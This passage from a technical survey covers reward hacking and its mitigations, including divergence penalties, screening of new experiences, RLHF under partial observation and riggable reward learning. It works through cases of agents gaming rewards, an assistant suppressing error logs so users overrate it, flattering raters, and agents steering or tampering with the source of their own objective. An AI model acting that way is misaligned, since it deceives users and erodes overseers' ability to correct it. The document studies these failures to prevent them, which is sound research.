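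Even the correct correlation places no limit on the true reward in situations that the reference policy never reaches. μ_ref is zero there, so χ² is infinite for any policy that visits them. In theory, this rules out every new situation, including good ones, but the discriminator only estimates the ratio, so in practice a policy can enter new situations without an infinite penalty. ORPO's traffic policy spent about 0.04% of its time in situations that the reference policy never visited. Training the discriminator for longer halved that share, and the max-min policy, with the same longer training, spent no time there. In glucose control and the pandemic simulator, the discriminator detected no new situations for any policy, though Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed some.

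### When no penalty strength works

A penalty has to be weak enough to allow a good change and strong enough to prevent a bad one. Suppose the reference policy has an observed return of 0, a genuinely better policy has a return of 2 at distance 1, and a hacking policy has a return of 10 at distance 3. With a penalty of λ per unit of distance, the better policy beats the reference only if λ is below 2. It beats the hacking policy only if 2 − λ > 10 − 3λ, or λ > 4, so no value of λ satisfies both conditions. If the hacking policy were at distance 6, any λ between 1.6 and 2 would work.

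In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) looked for such values of λ in four gridworlds. For each of ten random seeds, they trained a reference policy in a safe version of the task, a hacking policy on the observed reward and a good policy on the true reward. They then calculated whether any λ would rank the good policy first.

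In the game Rocks and Diamonds, no λ worked for any seed. The agent should collect diamonds, which are worth 1 point per step, and avoid rocks, which are worth −1, but a switch changes the observed reward for rocks to 10. In the other three tasks, the result depended on the divergence and on how the researchers turned learned values into action probabilities. Some λ worked for 0% to 60% of seeds in a box-moving task, 0% to 30% in a tomato-watering task, and 40% to 100% in a task with an absent supervisor.

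This tests the objective and not ORPO itself, which might have found a fourth policy that was safe and moderately better. A difference in reference policies probably explains why the result seems to conflict with ORPO's success at watering tomatoes. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their reference policy on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random, so it was already close to a very good policy. Opryshko and colleagues used one that had learned in a version of the task without the hack, and it was further from the best policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) likewise argues that a divergence penalty needs a good reference policy or a good proxy.

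### Screening each new experience

Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that doesn't limit distance at all. Modification-considering value learning (MCVL) decides which experiences the agent may learn from, using the agent's current estimate of what is valuable. The agent starts with a reward model and a value function trained on data that contain no hacking. The program then handles each new experience, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, as follows:

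1. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the program accepts the experience.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It runs both copies and estimates their returns with the current reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it does at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

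In the box task, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives 5 points each time the agent presses it. The copy that learns from those points keeps returning to the cell and moves the box down. The current reward model doesn't include the points, so this copy has a lower estimated return and the program discards the experience. The program accepts the points in a variant where collecting them doesn't interfere with moving the box.

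The training in step 2 has to be long enough to change the copy's behaviour. A version that compared the agent before and after a single update didn't reliably prevent hacking, because by the time one update changed the agent's actions, its value function already assigned a higher value to the hack.

If the estimated return of each copy is within ε of its true return, accepting an experience can't leave the agent more than 2ε worse off than ignoring it. But this limit applies to each experience separately, so losses could add up over many experiences. ε is also not guaranteed to be small.

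Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on the four gridworlds and on three simulated robot tasks with false bonuses, such as a faulty sensor that rewards hard impacts. The ordinary learning algorithm hacked the reward, while MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train on the robot tasks. The screening was often unnecessary, since an agent that never updated its initial reward model did equally well in five of the seven tasks. That agent failed where its model contained errors, including in the task with the absent supervisor, where it hacked the reward.

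Much of the protection therefore comes from the clean starting data. In the box task, 300 training steps in the safe version were enough to prevent hacking in every seed. Without any such steps, MCVL behaved like the ordinary algorithm. For the robots, random movements supplied clean data because they were unlikely to trigger the bonuses. For the gridworlds, the researchers built safe versions by removing the hack, which an engineer can do only after identifying it. If the starting data already reward the wrong behaviour, the screening will let more of it through. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent collects boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. The screening would not prevent this if the reward model had already learned to value boosts.

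Estimating the two copies' returns also requires predicting what each would do and where it would end up. Most of the tests used the true simulator for this. In the tomato task, stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered. MCVL avoided the bucket only because the researchers gave it a model that tracked the tomatoes' real condition.

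## When the evaluator sees only part of what happened, or can be influenced

The bucket that makes every tomato look watered could also fool a person who judged the agent through the agent's camera. In a monitored MDP the reward is sometimes hidden, whereas this person would always give a judgement but would be partly guessing. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by evaluating videos of it. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball.

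### Training on how good behaviour looks

Lang and colleagues model an evaluator who sees an observation O(ξ), such as a log file, instead of the full trajectory ξ. The evaluator assigns a probability B(ξ′ | o) to each trajectory ξ′ that might lie behind observation o, and judges the observation by the average return under that belief:

G_obs(ξ) = Σ_ξ′ B(ξ′ | O(ξ)) G(ξ′)

Ordinary RLHF assumes evaluators see everything. If a given trajectory always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs up to a constant. Training then maximises J_obs, the policy's average G_obs, instead of J, its average true return. DPO has the same problem. J_obs would equal J if the evaluator knew exactly which policy was acting and reasoned perfectly, but that is unrealistic, especially while training keeps changing the policy.

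The overestimation error E⁺ and underestimation error E⁻ of a trajectory are

E⁺(ξ) = max(0, G_obs(ξ) − G(ξ))

E⁻(ξ) = max(0, G(ξ) − G_obs(ξ))

At least one of them is always zero, so averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

J_obs(π) − J(π) = average E⁺ − average E⁻

A policy that looks best but isn't truly optimal has a higher J_obs and a lower J than a truly optimal policy that doesn't look best, so the left-hand side is larger for the first policy. Its average overestimation error must therefore be higher, its average underestimation error lower, or both.

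Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better than the optimal one and evaluators overestimate it more. The name doesn't imply that the system intends to deceive anyone. The second case is overjustification, in which evaluators underestimate the policy less than the optimal one, but its true return is lower. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The theorem shows that at least one of these failures must occur, but not how much true return is lost.

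### The hidden error message

In the full version of the software example, an assistant has installed graphics drivers, for a reward of 1. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, in which case a failure subtracts a further r because the user dislikes hidden failures.

When the log has no message about CUDA, let p_H be the probability that the user assigns to a hidden failure instead of no attempt. If the installation succeeds half the time and r = 1, the returns are:

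| Policy | True return | Apparent return, p_H = 0.5 | Apparent return, p_H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

A user who thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure rewards the assistant for hiding failures, while a more suspicious user gets the right policy.

The threshold depends only on what happens after a failure, because a success looks the same either way. A logged failure gives a total of 1 − 5 = −4. After a hidden one, the user's estimate is 1 − p_H(5 + r). Hiding therefore looks better when

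p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 83%. If the user minded hidden failures enough that r was 45, a suspicion of just over 10% would make honest logging look better. When Lang and colleagues trained policies on a simulated user's comparisons, the policies switched at exactly the predicted threshold.

More suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop. The true returns are 1 for stopping, −2.5 for installing openly and −3.4 for installing with errors suppressed. At p_H = 0.5, the apparent returns, in the same order, are −2, −2.5 and −0.7, so the assistant hides its failures. At p_H = 0.9, they are −4.4, −2.5 and −2.9, so the assistant overjustifies by openly attempting an installation that will probably fail, because stopping would look like a cover-up. No value of p_H makes stopping look best, since suppressing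 errors always looks better than stopping by p(10 + p_H(5 + r)), where p is the chance of success.

### Recovering the true return

If engineers know the evaluator's beliefs, they can sometimes work backwards from the ratings to the true return. In a second example, the assistant has installed the programming language Python and can either try to add NumPy, a package for numerical work, or stop. From that point on, the return is 5 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for stopping. If the installation succeeds quietly, it leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped. A detailed log proves the success but annoys the user, which reduces the return by 1.

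Suppose NumPy installs successfully half the time. Installing quietly is actually the best choice, with an average reward of 2. If the user thinks a log with no NumPy message means a 90% chance of success, they value that log at 4.5, so ordinary RLHF teaches the assistant to stop without trying to install NumPy. If they put the chance at only 10%, RLHF teaches it to produce the detailed log. Installing quietly never looks best, whatever the user believes, because stopping produces the same favourable log without the risk of a visible failure.

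A program that knows the 90% figure can solve 0.9x + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 to find that a quiet success is worth x = 5. It needs a separate estimate of the value of stopping, which it can get from other logs. It can learn the penalty for failure from a failed attempt to install NumPy before Python. Removing that penalty from the value of a log that shows Python installed and NumPy failed gives the value of installing Python alone.

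In general, two return functions produce the same comparisons if they differ by a constant plus some function G′ that satisfies

Σ_ξ B(ξ | o) G′(ξ) = 0 for every observation o

G′ must also be a sum of rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such functions the ambiguity. If the ambiguity contains only the zero function, the comparisons determine the true return up to a constant. Otherwise, the missing information can change which policy is best, whereas potential shaping cannot.

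The CUDA example has this problem. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only the average reward for the two kinds of success. If the user considers them equally likely, rewards of 0 for success without suppression and 20 for success with it fit the ratings as well as the true rewards of 10 and 10. With a 50% chance of success and r = 1, the return under the false rewards is 8 for suppressing errors and −1.5 for logging them. The program could therefore learn to hide failures even though it has a perfect model of the user's beliefs.

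Lang and colleagues tested four versions of the two examples with a simulated user whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a program that accounted for the beliefs found it in three versions. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ambiguity remained in that version.

They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the belief model causes only a small error in the inferred return. The size of the resulting error depends on the beliefs. In the NumPy example, assuming 80% when the user's true belief is 90% gives a value of 5.6 instead of 5. Assuming 5% when the true belief is 10% doubles the value to 10.

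### How to model what evaluators believe

A complete belief model needs a probability for every trajectory given every observation. With a hundred states and ten steps, there could be 10²⁰ trajectories. People don't hold beliefs in that form, and one evaluator's beliefs differ from another's. Learning the beliefs from the same ratings is difficult because either a strange belief or a strange preference can explain the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty with planners and rewards.

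Lang and Forré replace trajectories with features, the higher-level properties that people care about. The true return is a weighted sum of the features that a trajectory actually has, and the evaluator's rating applies the same weights to the features that the evaluator believes it has. For example, suppose an evaluator gives 3 points for a correct answer and 0.5 for a polite one. A polite answer that the evaluator thinks has a 50% chance of being correct scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2, and an impolite answer that is obviously correct scores 3. If engineers know these scores and what the evaluator believed about each answer, they can solve for both weights. They can then value a polite but wrong answer at 0.5, even if the evaluator believed it was correct.

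This works whenever the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted combination of feature beliefs that the evaluator forms about some observation. That condition is enough to make a model what Lang and Forré call complete, meaning that it leaves no ambiguity about the return. Learning from easy cases can then carry over to hard ones. The evaluator doesn't have to recognise the wrong answer, as long as we can infer from other ratings how much correctness matters.

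Engineers don't know people's exact features either, so Lang and Forré also define covering models, which can represent every pair of return and feedback functions that the person's real model allows. A complete covering model can replace the real one. In their example, a hand and a button are on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator sees the grid from below and can't tell which row the hand is in. If a program can assign any reward to any position, it could give +1 for pressing in one position and −1 in its mirror image, and no rating would reveal the mistake. Assuming that mirrored and rotated scenes have the same reward removes the ambiguity.

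One proposal for realistic tasks is to use large pretrained models to supply both the features and the beliefs. The idea is preliminary and is left for others to test. One sufficient condition is that a single linear translation turns the model's features into the evaluator's features and the model's beliefs about each observation into the evaluator's beliefs. Matching the beliefs may be difficult with a very perceptive model, because if a video fools the evaluator but not the model, the translation has to reproduce the evaluator's mistake.

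### Feedback that depends on the evaluator's state of mind

An evaluator who sees everything may still give ratings that depend on their own internal state, which the learner can't see. For example, a reader confused or irritated by the third paragraph may dislike a good fourth one. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, add this internal state u to the reward, which becomes r(s, u, a). The internal state depends on the whole history of the interaction, and the learner sees only the resulting feedback, such as a thumbs up.

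One could treat the entire history as the state and use an ordinary algorithm, but with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are about 10¹⁶ histories. Kausik and colleagues instead learn separately how the environment moves, which depends only on the present state and action, and how histories affect feedback. For their algorithm POR-UCRL, the total regret (lost return) over T episodes is at most about

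[p S √(HA) + Σ_h √(d_h c_h)] √T

ignoring constants and logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of an episode, and p is the number of steps with feedback. The first term is the price of learning the environment, and in the example it is about 63 if feedback comes once per episode. The second is the price of learning the feedback: c_h measures how many explanations of it the program must consider, and d_h how hard it is to rule them out by experiment. Because of the √T, the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

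The bound assumes that the history fully determines the internal state and that the true explanation is among those the program considers. Even then, the second term can be enormous. Kausik and colleagues illustrate this with a combination lock of H digits and A options per digit. If the only feedback comes at the end, every algorithm has regret of at least about √(AᴴT). For six digits with ten options each, Aᴴ is a million. If the lock clicks after each correct digit, someone who hears every click needs at most 60 tries. POR-UCRL's bound doesn't improve with the clicks, because the algorithm learns the feedback at each step separately. Kausik and colleagues prove a much better bound for GOLF, an algorithm that links the steps. The result supports asking people for feedback during a long task instead of only at the end.

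An algorithm that treats the strength of a preference between two policies as its reward will pair a good policy with a terrible one, because that produces the strongest preference. To avoid this, Kausik and colleagues compare only policies that could still be the best, and choose the pair whose comparison is most uncertain.

The model also defines the goal as satisfaction, whatever causes it. If flattery at the start of an answer makes readers like the rest of it more, a policy that maximises r(s, u, a) will flatter them. That is a mistake if the reader's mood affects the rating but not the value of the answer.

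### Learning that the agent can steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their reward while pursuing it, so their actions can affect what they learn. In their running example, a child decides on a career by asking one parent. The mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, and the child knows this. Success is easier in banking, where the reward is 10, than in medicine, where it is 1. Asking the mother costs 1 whichever career is right:

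| | Ask mother | Ask father |
|---|---|---|
| Return if banking is the right career | 9 | 10 |
| Return if medicine is the right career | 0 | 1 |
| Return by the reward the child then adopts | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father earns 1 more under either reward function. But a child who maximises the reward function it will end up with asks the mother, because her answer sets an easier goal. Armstrong and colleagues call this "sacrificing reward with certainty".

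To define the problem in general, let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process assigns to reward R after a complete history h. The expected reward function after that history is

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) R

The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the average

Σ_h P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable. In the example, asking the mother gives the banking reward and asking the father gives the medical one, so the process is riggable. In an unriggable process, the best policy never sacrifices reward with certainty. Any riggable process will lead to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of its rewards.

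The agent can also rig the process by not asking. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in a small gridworld. It knew that both parents would recommend medicine, but it gave banking and medicine equal weight as long as it asked neither of them. It went straight for the banker's money without asking. Its return was 4.9 by its own estimate and −0.1 by the reward either parent would have named.

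A process can be unriggable and still influenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other. Asking either parent gives the same expected reward function, half banking and half medicine, but when they disagree, the child's choice of which parent to ask decides the career. The process is uninfluenceable only if facts about the world determine the reward and the agent's actions just help to reveal them, as when both parents always agree.

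An unriggable process can still allow serious manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss, and should try to win with the colour it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, which would reward it for losing. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the program will swap them because losing is much easier than winning.

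### Constraints that the agent can change

The blog post *Intuitive examples of reward function learning?* applies the same idea to limits, under the name "variable constraints". A chief executive must maximise the share price, but the board of directors must approve the policy. If the executive can influence what the board approves, the executive partly controls the constraint that is supposed to limit them. A wedding planner with a fixed budget, by contrast, has an ordinary constrained problem unless they can persuade the couple to spend more.

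Suppose cutting maintenance would raise the share price by 10 and a safer plan would raise it by 4. The board would reject the cuts if it saw the full risks, but would accept them after a selective briefing that costs the executive 1. If a plan that breaks the constraint earns nothing, the returns are:

| Executive's choice | If the board's original standard applies | If the board accepts either plan |
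|---|---|---|
| Safer plan, no briefing | 4 | 4 |
| Maintenance cuts, no briefing | 0 | 10 |
| Maintenance cuts after the briefing | −1 | 9 |

Under either standard, the briefing only lowers the return from the cuts. But it also switches which column applies, from the first, where the executive can earn at most 4, to the second, where the executive earns 9. A Lagrangian solver would not detect this, because the board approves the plan and the measured violation is zero.

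### The price of a process nobody can steer

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write that reward itself. If the instruction refers instead to the reward that people would have written had they never switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. For the executive, the constraint would be what the board would have approved without the briefing, so the executive would choose the safer plan.

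In the gridworld, the counterfactual version of the agent treated the mother's answer as correct. When each parent was equally likely to recommend either career, it walked to the mother and earned an average reward of 5.0. The ordinary agent asked the father, who was nearer. It expected a reward of 5.2 but earned only 2.45 by the mother's standard.

This protection requires engineers to settle much more in advance. They must specify what would have happened without the agent's influence, and define terms as basic as "asking" and "parent". The protection also excludes the effect of honest explanations. If the board had rejected a good plan because it misunderstood the figures, the executive could not win approval by correcting the mistake, unless the designers had defined the counterfactual as what a properly informed board would approve.

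People also lose the ability to correct the objective freely. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Avoiding riggability therefore conflicts with updating the reward model as the policy improves, which is one of the better remedies for overoptimisation. The conflict is less severe if each round of training uses a fixed reward model and doesn't reward the policy for its effect on later reward models. The conflict is hardest to avoid for an agent that keeps learning from people while it works for them.

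Even an uninfluenceable objective can reward manipulation if it refers to people's reactions. If designers permanently fix the objective as the number of board approvals, the executive cannot change it but can still increase the number by misleading the board.
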